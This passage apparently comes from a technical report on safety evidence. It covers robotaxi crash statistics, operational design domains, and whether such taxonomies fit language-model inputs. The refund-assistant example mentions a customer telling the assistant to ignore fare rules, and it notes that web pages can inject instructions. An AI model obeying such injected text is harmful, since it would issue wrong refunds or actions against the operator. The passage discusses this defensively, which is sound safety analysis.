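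In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published an independent comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the narrative of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. This was necessary because companies have to report minor scrapes that human drivers seldom report. Only 22% of the incidents met this test.

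The intervals in the table are calculated from the published counts and percentages. They treat the human rate as exact, so they reflect only chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes or claims.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo's count | Difference from human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di Lillo and colleagues | 25.3 million | Bodily-injury insurance claims | 2 | −92% | −71% to −99% |
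| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to the police | 64 | −68% | −59% to −75% |
| Waymo, June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 183 | −82% | −79% to −85% |
| Waymo, June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 3 | −95% | −85% to −99% |

Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have crashed less often than human drivers where they operate. The rows are not independent, since they share many early miles, but they use different outcomes and the IIHS researchers do not work for Waymo. Choices about the human benchmark could shift the figures by more than the intervals suggest. For example, Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that drivers don't report, but doesn't do this for serious injuries.

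The results vary by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction in injury crashes. Both may be correct, because Waymo counts injury crashes instead of police-reportable ones, covers 18 more months, and adjusts the human benchmark for the parts of the city where its cars drive most. The gap is a good reason to include the definition when quoting either figure for San Francisco.

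In a 2016 discussion of Kalra and Paddock's work, another engineer calculated that a million miles would be enough to compare ordinary crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that this holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as for the human drivers. Waymo matches conditions mainly by location, using human data from the counties where it operates and giving more weight to the areas where it drives more. It argues that this implicitly accounts for many differences in driving conditions. This argument is reasonable for street layout and traffic, but less so for storms in which Waymo suspends service and people keep driving.

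*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crashes, which doesn't require mileage. This lets it include companies that do not publish their miles, but it cannot show whether any of them is safer. For example, rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the human benchmark, yet Waymo's rate of these crashes is 48% lower than the human rate. Their share is larger only because Waymo's rate of other injury crashes is lower by an even greater percentage.

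### Taking the results to another city

A crash rate from service is an average over the conditions the fleet encountered. To predict the rate in another city, a developer has to divide the record into the taxonomy's categories and weight the crash rate in each by that category's share of exposure in the new city. Suppose the invented robotaxi service expands, with the same car, to a city where 30% of trips take place in rain, the shares of dry days and nights shrink in proportion, and conditions missing from the taxonomy remain at 0.1%. The estimate rises from 3.04 to 4.94 failures per 100,000 trips.

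A developer whose record contains no failures can still reweight the upper bound. Leaving aside conditions missing from the taxonomy, let *e*′ᵢ be the exposure in the new city. The new risk is

*R*′ = Σ *e*′ᵢ*f*ᵢ = Σ (*e*′ᵢ/*e*ᵢ) *e*ᵢ*f*ᵢ,

so it cannot exceed the old risk multiplied by the largest of the ratios *e*′ᵢ/*e*ᵢ. If rain goes from 8% to 30% of trips, that ratio is 3.75. The bound from 30,000 clean trips therefore weakens from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,700. If the new city also has snow on 1% of trips and the old city had none, the ratio has no upper limit. The worst case for the snow alone adds 1 in 100.

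The calculation assumes that rain is equally difficult in both cities. If one has drizzle and the other has cloudbursts, the developer needs finer classes, but then fewer of the 30,000 trips fall in each class and the bounds get weaker. A taxonomy shows which parts of the old evidence the developer is relying on, but it doesn't create evidence about the new city.

Jang considers the same difficulty from the position of an insurer who has to set a price before any cars arrive. In the basic method, the estimate for a city is *Z* times its own record plus (1 − *Z*) times the average of all cities, where *Z* = *w*/(*w* + *K*). The amount of driving in that city is *w*, and *K* is larger when the records are noisier or the cities are more alike. Jang analysed 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas and found values of *Z* from 0.12 to 0.46. The average of all cities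 therefore had more than half the weight in each city's estimate, even though some cities had tens of millions of miles of driving.

Ordinary averaging treats every other city as equally relevant. Jang's model gives more weight to similar ones, using a neural network trained on roads, population, land use and past crashes in small areas about 460 metres across. Downtown Phoenix, for example, may resemble downtown Austin more than its own suburbs. The idea is promising, but Jang calculates that the model's advantage over ordinary averaging would be detectable only with about twelve cities in service. The network also learns similarity from human crashes, and the streets that are hard for people may differ from those that are hard for an automated car.

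Seasons raise the same problem within one city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) treats winter and summer as two target operational domains. A clean record in winter proves nothing about summer unless something connects the two, because a system could in principle perform perfectly in winter and poorly in summer. The paper's framework therefore requires engineers to state in advance how confident they are that the failure rate is low in each season, then calculates the minimum confidence about summer that follows.

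New software also makes old evidence less reliable. Jang notes that the Waymo system of mid-2023 did not pose the same risk as that of mid-2024, so an average over both may be inaccurate for each. The school bus fault described earlier arrived with a single release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, a 2026 paper, reviews methods for applying evidence from an old version to a new one if engineers can justify assuming that the new version is an improvement. It also describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys in stages and uses each period of safe operation to support a slightly larger one. This limits the harm if the initial assumptions are wrong, and seems better suited to a changing product than one large demonstration before launch.

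### What each claim needs

The table lists claims a developer might make in a safety case, from easiest to hardest to support, followed by the comparison with human drivers.

| Claim | What it needs beyond the taxonomy | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "The ODD is well defined" | Limits with units and methods of measurement; rules that link attributes; a declared mode | Whether the vehicle drives well inside the boundary or detects leaving it |
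| "Every pair was tested" | A record of the conditions in each test; the classes used; a reason for each pair left out | Whether the vehicle passed; larger combinations; behaviour within each class |
| "The tests match real exposure" | A random sample of trips from the intended service, or joint exposure figures for its place and season | How often the vehicle fails |
| "The risk is below *x*" | A definition of failure; about 3/*x* randomly sampled trips without one, or failure rates and joint exposures for every cell; validation of any simulation; a bound on conditions the tests left out | Other places, seasons and software versions |
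| "The risk is below *x* in a new city" | Exposure there; evidence that failure rates in each cell carry over; a bound on conditions new to the vehicle | Later changes to the city, the service or the software |
| "The service crashes less often than human drivers here" | Miles, crashes and a matched human benchmark, with no taxonomy required | Conditions in which the service did not run |

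## Which features would a taxonomy of language-model inputs need to reproduce?

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to write replies. Its input consists of the user's message, the earlier conversation, the instructions of the company running the service, and the results of any tools, such as a web search. A developer who wants to claim that "every pair was tested" needs a taxonomy of these inputs. The claim is meaningful only if the taxonomy's attributes work the way road type and rainfall do in an operational design domain.

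A company doesn't need a taxonomy to put an upper bound on the risk per conversation. It can check a random sample, as with robotaxi trips, and the bound holds as long as its customers and software stay the same. It does need a taxonomy to work out which kinds of conversations its tests missed, or how the risk would change with different customers.

### Hierarchy, units and rules

The concept paper for ASAM's *OpenODD* sorts the requirements for its language into fifteen clusters, including hierarchy, compulsory units, conditional rules and a yes-or-no boundary. Hardly any of these are specific to roads. An engineer could write a rule for emails in one of the draft syntaxes, such as `UNSUITABLE Complaint WHEN Angry`. A program could apply this rule once somebody had decided which complaints count as angry.

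The hierarchy may be the least useful feature to reproduce. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes tree-like structures as too simple even for a complex driving ODD and favors ontologies, which also record the logical relationships between things.

ASAM wants the attributes in an ODD to be measurable and verifiable. Developers can measure rainfall with a gauge, which gives the same reading whichever car is on the road. The effects of rain are also mostly gradual, so a car that copes with 5 mm/h will probably cope with 5.1, and weather services already publish rainfall statistics. Rainfall has these properties independently of the standards, so copying the standards' format will not give them to language-model inputs. In text, for example, a small change can have a large effect. "Refund me in vouchers" and "don't refund me in vouchers" differ by one word but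 call for opposite actions.

### Seven requirements

The table lists what the driving claims depend on. Driving itself meets several of these requirements only in part, as the last column shows.

| | Requirement | What fails without it | Where driving falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observers can determine an attribute's value without running the system, and they agree on it | "The ODD is well defined" | BSI gives no units for traffic density |
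| 2 | Classes do not overlap, and together they exhaust the chosen list | "Every pair was tested", because the percentage has no fixed total | One okta of cloud belongs to two of BSI's classes |
| 3 | The service can decide during operation whether an input is inside the domain | Applying "the risk is below *x*" to a service that may have left its ODD unnoticed | A car may not detect ice until its tyres slip |
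| 4 | Attributes bear on failure, so the system handles inputs in one cell alike | "The risk is below *x* in a new city", and any claim in which a few tests stand for a cell | A neural network labelled street art as a bus |
| 5 | Joint frequencies are measurable and fairly stable, and nobody sets them to cause failures | "The tests match real exposure" | Drivers cut in more often in front of a car that leaves a long gap |
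| 6 | A safe response exists outside the domain | "The risk is below *x*" for the whole service, including inputs outside the ODD | Robotaxis that stopped at floodwater blocked traffic |
| 7 | Every extension of the taxonomy has a version | Comparing any of these claims before and after a revision | "PAS 1883" has named two different documents |

Requirement 1 rules out attributes such as "difficult question". If "difficult" means that the model answers wrongly, the failure rate in that class is 100% by definition, and nobody can assign a question to the class before the model answers.

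Agreement between observers matters most for rare classes. Suppose 1% of messages to a chat service contain a legal threat, and the system fails on 10% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The people labelling the messages miss one threat in ten and wrongly see a threat in 2% of ordinary messages. They will label 2.9% of messages as threats, and more than two-thirds of those labels will be wrong, so the measured failure rate for threats will be 3.2%. The estimate of total risk for this service will still be right, because each failure counts once whatever its label. But if the developer uses these measured failure rates to predict the risk for a service where 20% of messages contain threats, the estimate will be 0.7% instead of the true 2.1%.

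A developer might use a second neural network to label the messages, but that network would need its own evidence that it works reliably. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes learned detectors of unfamiliar inputs because such a detector "would itself require another ODD".

Requirement 2 is harder to meet for messages than for roads, because one message can ask for several things. A stranded passenger may ask for a refund, the return of a lost suitcase and a seat on the next flight. If a taxonomy has eight types of request and a message can combine them freely, the developer needs eight yes-or-no attributes, which have 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Adding "other" makes any list exhaustive, but a successful test on one message in "other" is little evidence that the model will handle another one correctly.

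A detector that flags inputs unlike the training data may not satisfy requirement 3. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that a trained model only approximates its ODD, so some conditions inside the ODD may be poorly represented in the model. The detector may therefore flag a permitted condition. It may also accept a forbidden one, which is the greater danger with language models. The training data for a model trained on much of the public web includes many poems, so the detector will treat a request for a poem as familiar even if the service is meant only to handle refunds.

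Requirement 4 depends more than the others on how the system works inside. Ryan and McDermid cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. BSI's taxonomy has entries for both pedestrians and cyclists, and a developer could have tested both without discovering this problem.

A similar difficulty arises with agents, which are language models that choose their own steps and use tools. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that proposes two troop movements. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main force an hour before that force is committed. A tester who sorts actions by type would class both as reassignments and might test only the harmless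 one. The paper concludes that two prompts that appear to belong to the same class may no longer lead to the same behaviour.

Requirement 5 excludes people who look for failures on purpose. Rain does not fall more often on the cars that handle it worst, but someone who finds a message that tricks a language model can send it again or post it online. If a share *a* of inputs comes from people who know the worst cell, the risk becomes

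*R* = (1 − *a*) Σ *e*ᵢ*f*ᵢ + *a* max *f*ᵢ.

Suppose ordinary users encounter one failure in 100,000 messages, and the system fails half the time in its worst cell. If one message in 1,000 comes from someone exploiting that cell, the total rises to about 51 failures in 100,000, all but one of them deliberately caused. Exposure figures from ordinary users are a poor measure of this risk, which depends on the share of messages that exploit the worst cell and the failure rate there.

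### An airline refund assistant

A hypothetical airline refund service illustrates how far a narrow service can meet these requirements. The airline uses a language model to answer customers who want refunds. The service's ODD has five attributes and is written in restrictive mode.

| Attribute | Values inside the ODD | How the airline determines the value |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English, French, Spanish | A language-detection program |
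| Request type | Airline cancelled, passenger cancelled, delay, status of an earlier refund | A menu, checked against the booking record |
| Message length | Up to 50 words, 51–200, 201–500 | A word count |
| Conversation turn | First, 2–5, 6–20 | A count of the customer's messages |
| Available tools | Look up a booking; look up a booking and issue a refund | The service's settings |

The attributes have 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 216 combinations. The refund tool becomes available only after the first turn, once separate software has checked the customer's identity. This conditional rule removes 36 combinations and leaves 180. Ten tests of each would take 1,800 simulated conversations, which the airline could run in a day. The road example, with four values for each of ten attributes, needed over ten million tests.

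Most of the values are easy to determine. Counting words is simpler than measuring rain, and the available tools are listed in the settings. Language is occasionally ambiguous, such as when a Spanish customer pastes in an English email. Request type would be the least reliable attribute if the airline had to infer it from the message. "My flight was five hours late, so I went home" could describe a delay or a cancellation by the passenger. The airline can resolve most such cases from the menu and booking record, without a second neural network, and assign each request one type. A customer with two requests can make them one after the other.

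Exposure is also easier to measure than on the road. The airline can log every conversation with all five attributes, so it gets joint frequencies without the matching of trips to weather records that driving data requires. But the frequencies are less stable than they look. During a strike, "airline cancelled" could go from a small share of requests to nearly all of them. Conversation turn also depends partly on the assistant, because customers who get poor answers keep writing. An improved model would shorten conversations and so change the exposure figures.

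The assistant falls furthest short on requirement 4. For example, two customers might each write a first message of about 40 words in English about a flight they cancelled themselves. One asks what the fare rules allow. The other says that an employee promised a full refund by phone, and tells the assistant to ignore the fare rules. Both messages fall in the same cell, but the second is much more likely to cause a wrong refund. The airline could add attributes for claimed promises and embedded instructions, but people would disagree more about how to label a message on these attributes than about its word count, and customers would find other ways to persuade the assistant.

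The airline can compensate by limiting what the tool does. If the refund tool rejects any amount above the fare and pays only to the original card, no message can make it pay out more than the fare, even a kind of message that nobody has thought of. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes lists of allowed and denied tools with a default for everything else, which is much like choosing restrictive or permissive mode. The airline should program the refund limit into the tool, because a limit written in ordinary language relies on the model to comply. The assistant could still promise too much, though, because the tool doesn't control what the assistant writes.

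Outside the ODD, the assistant can send a fixed message and pass the customer to an employee. Waiting for an answer is usually less dangerous than stopping in a live traffic lane, so requirement 6 is easier to meet here than on the road. The handover still needs enough employees, and a strike could create a backlog like Waymo's during the San Francisco power cut. Having separate software decide when to hand over would also be safer, since *OffTopicEval* (2025) found that none of the models it evaluated could reliably refuse requests outside their assigned purpose.

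A coverage report should state which version of the taxonomy it uses. If the airline adds German, the number of cells rises from 180 to 240, and coverage falls from 100% to 75% although no test result has changed. Without the version, the drop would look like lost evidence. The airline should also record changes to the model, its instructions and its tools. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) calls for something similar in safety cases, which would state what is inside the assured boundary, what is out of scope, and how the system can change while the claim still applies.

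### Removing the limits on task and tools

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) separates domain-specific agents from general-purpose ones by the range of tasks they support. Its general-purpose examples include agents that can edit files, run commands and use the internet. The refund assistant would become general-purpose if the airline removed the limits on its tasks and tools.

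Suppose the airline first removes the limit on tasks. Language, length and turn are as easy to measure as before, but request type no longer has a short list of values. The airline could keep the list exhaustive by adding "other", which would include recipes, tax questions and requests for medical advice. Requirement 4 fails first, because a correct recipe is no evidence that the model will get a drug dose right. A longer list of topics would help, but "medical advice" would still include both a question about hay fever and one about combining two heart drugs.

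The boundary also serves no purpose if every request is allowed, because every message is then inside the ODD and none can trigger a handover by being off-topic. Level 5 driving has no ODD limit either, but SAE International measures it against a typically skilled human driver. A general-purpose assistant has no human equivalent to be measured against, because nobody is skilled at everything from Korean poetry to tax law.

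Suppose the airline gives the assistant web search, email and the ability to run code. Requirement 1 fails next, because part of the input does not exist until the system runs. Richard and colleagues point out that agents fetch material as they work, so testers cannot set all of it in advance. Their example is a surveillance system that decides which sensors to consult. If it consults different ones in fog, a tester who compares clear and foggy conditions has changed both the weather and the information the system receives.

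Web access also makes requirement 5 harder to meet. An attacker no longer has to write to the assistant directly, because anyone who can publish a web page can put text into the assistant's input, and the model may treat that text as an instruction.

The number of tool combinations also grows quickly. If the airline can switch each of 20 tools on or off separately, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets, as many as the cells in the ten-attribute road example. The order of use matters too, since looking up a booking before deleting it is different from looking it up afterwards. If the assistant can choose any of the 20 tools at each of ten steps, there are about ten trillion possible sequences, not counting what it types into each tool.

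A safe response is harder to find once the assistant can take actions. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's files may leave them split between two places, and it cannot unsend an email. The airline could require approval before such actions, but that would restore part of the limit it has just removed. Versioning is the feature least affected, because the airline can still number each edition of its taxonomy, though not the changes to every website the assistant reads.

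### Can a general-purpose model have an operational design domain?

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, proposed extending ODDs from cars to AI systems in general, including language models. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models have so many applications that assessing their risks is intractable without a defined operating envelope. She draws a comparison with aircraft certification, in which regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. She therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

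Her taxonomy has five categories. "Application/domain" lists 17 fields, such as health and law. "Users/agents" includes both the people who type into the system and the people whose data it uses. "Vector" covers the routes by which harm can arise, from training data to the user interface. The other two are protected characteristics, such as race and disability, and assets, such as computing power and money. Assessors go through the categories together to find hazards. One of her examples is a skin-cancer classifier that misses cancers on non-white skin because its training data under-represented some groups. Its entry combines health, end user, training data and race, with data as the asset.

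The taxonomy works well for finding hazards, but it does not support claims about coverage or exposure. Its entries describe a whole deployment, so most of them can't be used to label a single message. Khlaaf acknowledges that some subcategories overlap, and "data" appears under both vector and assets. The overlap does little harm when searching for hazards, because finding the same one twice only wastes time, but it would make counts inaccurate. She also leaves the likelihood of each hazard outside the paper's scope.

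Later proposals stay closer to driving. Stettinger's *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* applies ODDs to systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives language-model agents an ODD with five dimensions. Three are familiar from driving: the physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, and context such as time of day. The other two are governance, such as who has authorised the agent, and social context, such as privacy. If a yes-or-no check returns no, the agent switches to a restricted plan or a human takes over.

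Bensalem and colleagues use the example of a care robot that has to visit three rooms. One is closed for a clinical procedure, so the ODD check blocks that visit. The corridor to another is dimly lit but still inside the ODD, provided the robot keeps below a set speed. The example is persuasive for a robot, which has a light sensor and a list of closed rooms, but a chat assistant has no physical surroundings to measure. They also hold that nobody can list all the possible failures of such agents at design time. Their ODD limits where an agent may act, but testers can't use it to determine which inputs the agent will handle alike.

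One objection is that general-purpose systems lack the boundaries these methods need. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) states that traditional safety cases rely on well-specified boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes, and that generative and agentic AI "are the opposite". It proposes new safety case templates in response. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He argues that safety belongs to a whole system of software, people and procedures in a particular setting, so nobody can make a claim about a model's safety without that setting. He also cites the "curse of flexibility", in which software becomes so adaptable that nobody understands what it should or should not do.

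Neither Khlaaf nor Dobbe thinks anyone can show that a model is safe apart from its use. Khlaaf would define a domain for each use, whereas Dobbe thinks that many safety-critical settings should use simpler models instead. The refund assistant gives both views some support. The airline can describe and test a narrow service, as Khlaaf hopes. But even with an ODD for its inputs, the model can still write about anything, whereas a motorway feature that leaves its ODD may drive badly but can only steer, brake and accelerate.

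Richard and colleagues consider a driving ODD "relatively statable in advance" because the kinds of road, weather and speed are known, while a battlefield contains opponents who try to defeat any description. They still think that a declared set of missions could provide the missing denominator for coverage of military agents. That seems right, since a developer may choose any finite list to test against, but the list would not provide exposure, because how often each situation occurs depends partly on the opponent.

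A safety case does not have to start from a list of inputs. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that established methods transfer to the most capable models, although they expect many quantitative ones to struggle. They say that safety management always begins by scoping the system and its context, but their worked example starts from the broad goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They then examine two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, they look for controls during development, deployment and use. This approach avoids dividing all possible messages into cells, but it gives no coverage percentage or overall failure rate, and it leaves out any hazard that the developers haven't listed.

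Khlaaf's rule of one assessment per use also raises the question of who would carry out each assessment. A car maker designs a feature, writes its ODD and tests it. With a language model, one company may build the model and thousands of others may use it. The airline knows its customers and its refund tool, but it probably did not train the model and may not know when a new version will behave differently. The model's developer knows about the new version but not about the refund tool. To keep the assistant's safety case up to date, the airline would need notice of each change from the developer, early enough to rerun its 1,800 tests before the change took effect.

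## How far do existing descriptions of language-model use meet those requirements?

The largest published descriptions of what people type into language models come from OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude. Both companies designed their categories to study the economy, so they group uses by purpose rather than by the conditions in which a model fails. These descriptions are still the nearest equivalent to traffic counts for language-model inputs.

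### Do observers agree on the labels?

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. A language model labelled each message, using up to ten earlier messages as context, so that no person had to read it. The labels recorded whether the message was for work, which of 24 categories it belonged to, and whether the user was asking for information, wanted the model to do something, or was expressing a view or feeling. The 24 categories were grouped into seven topics, such as "Writing". Two further classifiers covered work activities and the user's apparent satisfaction.

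Most of these labels describe what the user intends, which nobody can observe directly. Chatterji and colleagues therefore compared the program's labels with human ones on a set of public conversations. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about the study's methods, reports that there were only 149 of these and that the human labellers often disagreed. Researchers measure such agreement with a statistic called kappa,

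*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the labellers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Between people, it was 0.46 for topics and 0.13 for satisfaction. If people disagree this much about a message's topic, a program's label for it cannot be much more reliable.

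Roy Chowdhury and Garimella tested the companies' categories independently in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026). They collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and one of the two researchers labelled 194 conversations by hand. Agreement between the program's labels and the hand labels, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for Anthropic's division into work, coursework and personal use, and 0.55 for OpenAI's division into asking, doing and expressing. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports 0.715 for its own labels, based on 100 conversations. Broad purposes therefore seem about as easy to label as an ODD developer could hope, but intentions are much harder.

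Most of the trouble came from the "Expressing" class. The program found 78% of the conversations that the human reader put in this class, but only 35% of the conversations it labelled "Expressing" belonged there. If it labels 20% of conversations "Expressing", the true share is about 0.20 × 0.35 / 0.78 = 9%. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sensibly treat the labelled share as an upper bound.

The classes also overlap. One of the researchers read 400 "Expressing" conversations and found that nearly all of them also contained a request. For example, one user listed symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. The two studies also define "Expressing" differently. Chatterji and colleagues include any message that is neither a question nor a task, whereas Roy Chowdhury and Garimella require emotions, statements or reflections and put the rest in "Other". Comparing the two studies'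 percentages would therefore repeat the confusion over "heavy rain" in AVSC's and BSI's vocabularies.

A program can also create its own classes by grouping similar conversations. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did this separately for each country, they got 36 to 53 topics per country, with 5% to 9% of conversations left ungrouped. The method revealed uses that OpenAI's categories had hidden, but a developer could not compare coverage between countries if each had its own list of topics. Even language was hard to classify, because the detection program often misidentifies Hindi and Urdu written in Latin letters. For three of the countries, the researchers therefore recorded only whether a conversation was in English.

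### How fast the mix of requests changes

The figures from Chatterji and colleagues show how much the use of one service changed in a year.

| Share of ChatGPT messages | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Not for work | 53% | 73% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | About 5% |
| Multimedia, such as making images | 2% | Just over 7% |

If a developer had checked 30,000 randomly chosen conversations in mid-2024 and found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 1 in 10,000. Over the next year, multimedia's share grew to about 3.5 times its earlier level. The same reweighting as for a robotaxi service that moves to a rainier city would then give a bound of at best about 1 in 2,900, even if the model and the messages within each topic had stayed the same.

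Growth has been slower since. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports multimedia's share as 7.8% worldwide but above 10% in Brazil and Colombia. A developer who used worldwide exposure figures for a launch in Brazil would therefore underestimate multimedia's share there.

Claude's traffic has also shifted quickly. The ten most common tasks' share of Claude.ai traffic fell from 24% in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, according to NeuronFeed's summary of Anthropic's Economic Index, a recurring report on how people use Claude. PPC Land reported that over the same three months, two kinds of automated workflow at least doubled their share of the traffic that reaches Claude through other companies' software. But Anthropic (2026) took the February sample from a single week, so some of the change may be seasonal.

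Later data show that a single week can be misleading. In the June edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) reports that personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A developer can plan for such changes, as for winter rain, by weighting test results according to the calendar. New features and new groups of users are harder to plan for.

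Samples this large also make it possible to estimate joint frequencies. OpenAI's 24 categories, three intentions and two purposes give 144 possible combinations, so 1.1 million messages average about 7,600 per combination.

But the published figures omit much of what a safety case would need. Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations, users who had opted out of sharing data for training, and banned accounts, some of which probably belong to people who deliberately look for failures. OpenAI's continuing series, *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026 but excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI (2026) also withholds figures for small groups and adds random noise to the rest. These measures protect privacy well but hide the rare cells that may contribute most of the risk. Only OpenAI could calculate more detailed figures.

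Agents make the record even less complete. Anthropic says chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use its models, and calls accurate classification of Claude's work "a moving target".

### Does the model treat messages in one class alike?

The study by Chatterji and colleagues contains a rough measure of how well ChatGPT performs on each topic. A program used the user's next message to classify the previous answer as good or bad. Among answers that received a rating, good ones outnumbered bad ones by more than seven to one for self-expression, but by only 2.7 to one for technical help and 1.7 to one for multimedia. The failure rate therefore seems to depend on topic, but the evidence is weak because human labellers hardly agreed about satisfaction and a user may be pleased with a wrong answer.

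Differences between topics are also weak evidence of differences within one. A more direct test is to reword a request without changing its meaning and check whether the model treats both versions alike. Messages in the same class usually differ much more than two wordings of one request, so a model that fails this test is unlikely to treat the whole class alike.

Early studies found that models were sensitive to the format and wording of prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues, which found that accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. In the same period, Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models across 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the prompts could change the models' ranking.

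Some of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) point out that rigid answer matching can mark a correct answer wrong because it uses a synonym. When they had a language model judge the answers instead, scores varied substantially less between wordings and the rankings became more consistent. They conclude that modern models are more robust than people had believed. This convincingly explains much of the variation, although a judging model may also miss real differences between answers.

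A few wordings can work badly even when the average difference between wordings is small. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes a benchmark on which even strong open models did much worse with the least favourable wording, which was often hard to predict. Average performance matters most when the users are ordinary customers, but performance on the worst wording matters most when they are searching for failures.

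*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, improved the method by checking its rewritten prompts. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts, and two other models separately checked each rewrite for changes in meaning, lost constraints, unnatural English and wording that had barely changed. They rejected 23 rewrites (8%), which suggests that experiments without such checks may mistake changes of meaning for sensitivity to wording. The researchers also read 50 of the 262 accepted rewrites and found no changes of meaning, though about one in 20 of the full set could still be faulty.

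The study compares how often models make a given choice before and after the rewording. This comparison suits the study's purpose, but changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 10% of answers switch from yes to no and another 10% switch from no to yes, the overall rate stays the same. To test whether a model treats all requests in a class alike, researchers would need to report how many individual requests change from success to failure. Nobody seems to have published that figure for the strongest models of late 2026.

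### Do tests with higher coverage find more failures?

The closest equivalent to ODD-based testing comes from a car maker. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) tests in-car assistants, including one from BMW, that recommend places to visit. A typical request is for an Italian restaurant with a rating of at least 4. Requests are described by 13 attributes: six for content, such as cuisine and parking; four for style, such as politeness and slang; and three for disturbances, such as missing words or an added "hm". These attributes have 11,664,000 possible combinations. Rules remove nonsensical combinations, such as a choice of cuisine at a hospital, and a language model turns each remaining one into a sentence.

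Sorokin and colleagues compared choosing tests at random, by 4-way coverage, and by a guided search. The guided search starts with random combinations of attributes, then mixes and alters those of the requests on which the assistant did worst. Each run lasted three hours and contained about 1,000 tests, so it covered less than 0.01% of the cells. On average, the assistant failed 2.5 times as often on tests chosen by the guided search as on those chosen by the other methods.

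Choosing tests for coverage brought little benefit over choosing them at random. The researchers grouped all the failures by similarity and counted how many groups each method reached. With GPT-5-Chat, 4-way coverage reached 88% of the groups for one assistant and 95% for the other, while random choice reached 87% and 96%. In a separate experiment on unsafe answers, the two methods also found similar numbers of failures. Coverage may have added so little because random tests already include many combinations of attributes.

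The success of the guided search gives a taxonomy more support, because recombining the attributes of the worst requests would not have produced more failures if the 13 attributes were unrelated to failure. The attributes therefore predict where this assistant fails, although the experiment doesn't show that all requests in one cell have similar outcomes.

The guided search's failure rates are not suitable for estimating risk. The lowest was 24%, for GPT-5-Chat, but the search deliberately concentrates on difficult requests, as a robotaxi team would if it ran half its rain tests in blinding spray. The definition of failure is also broad, since an answer could lose points for being wordy or not offering a next step. Human raters agreed only moderately on wordiness.

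*M$^3$-Test* (2026), on models that answer questions about pictures, shows that a coverage percentage also depends on how testers split the attributes. Suppose they can alter both the picture and the question in three ways, each at three strengths. If they treat "picture version" and "question version" as two attributes with nine values each, covering every pair of values takes 81 tests. If they separate the kind of change from its strength, they have four attributes with three values each and need only nine tests. Both sets achieve 100% pair coverage. *M$^3$-Test* therefore evaluates a set of tests by the failures it exposes on questions that the model otherwise answers correctly. The paper also cites evidence that higher neuron coverage does not reliably reveal more defects.

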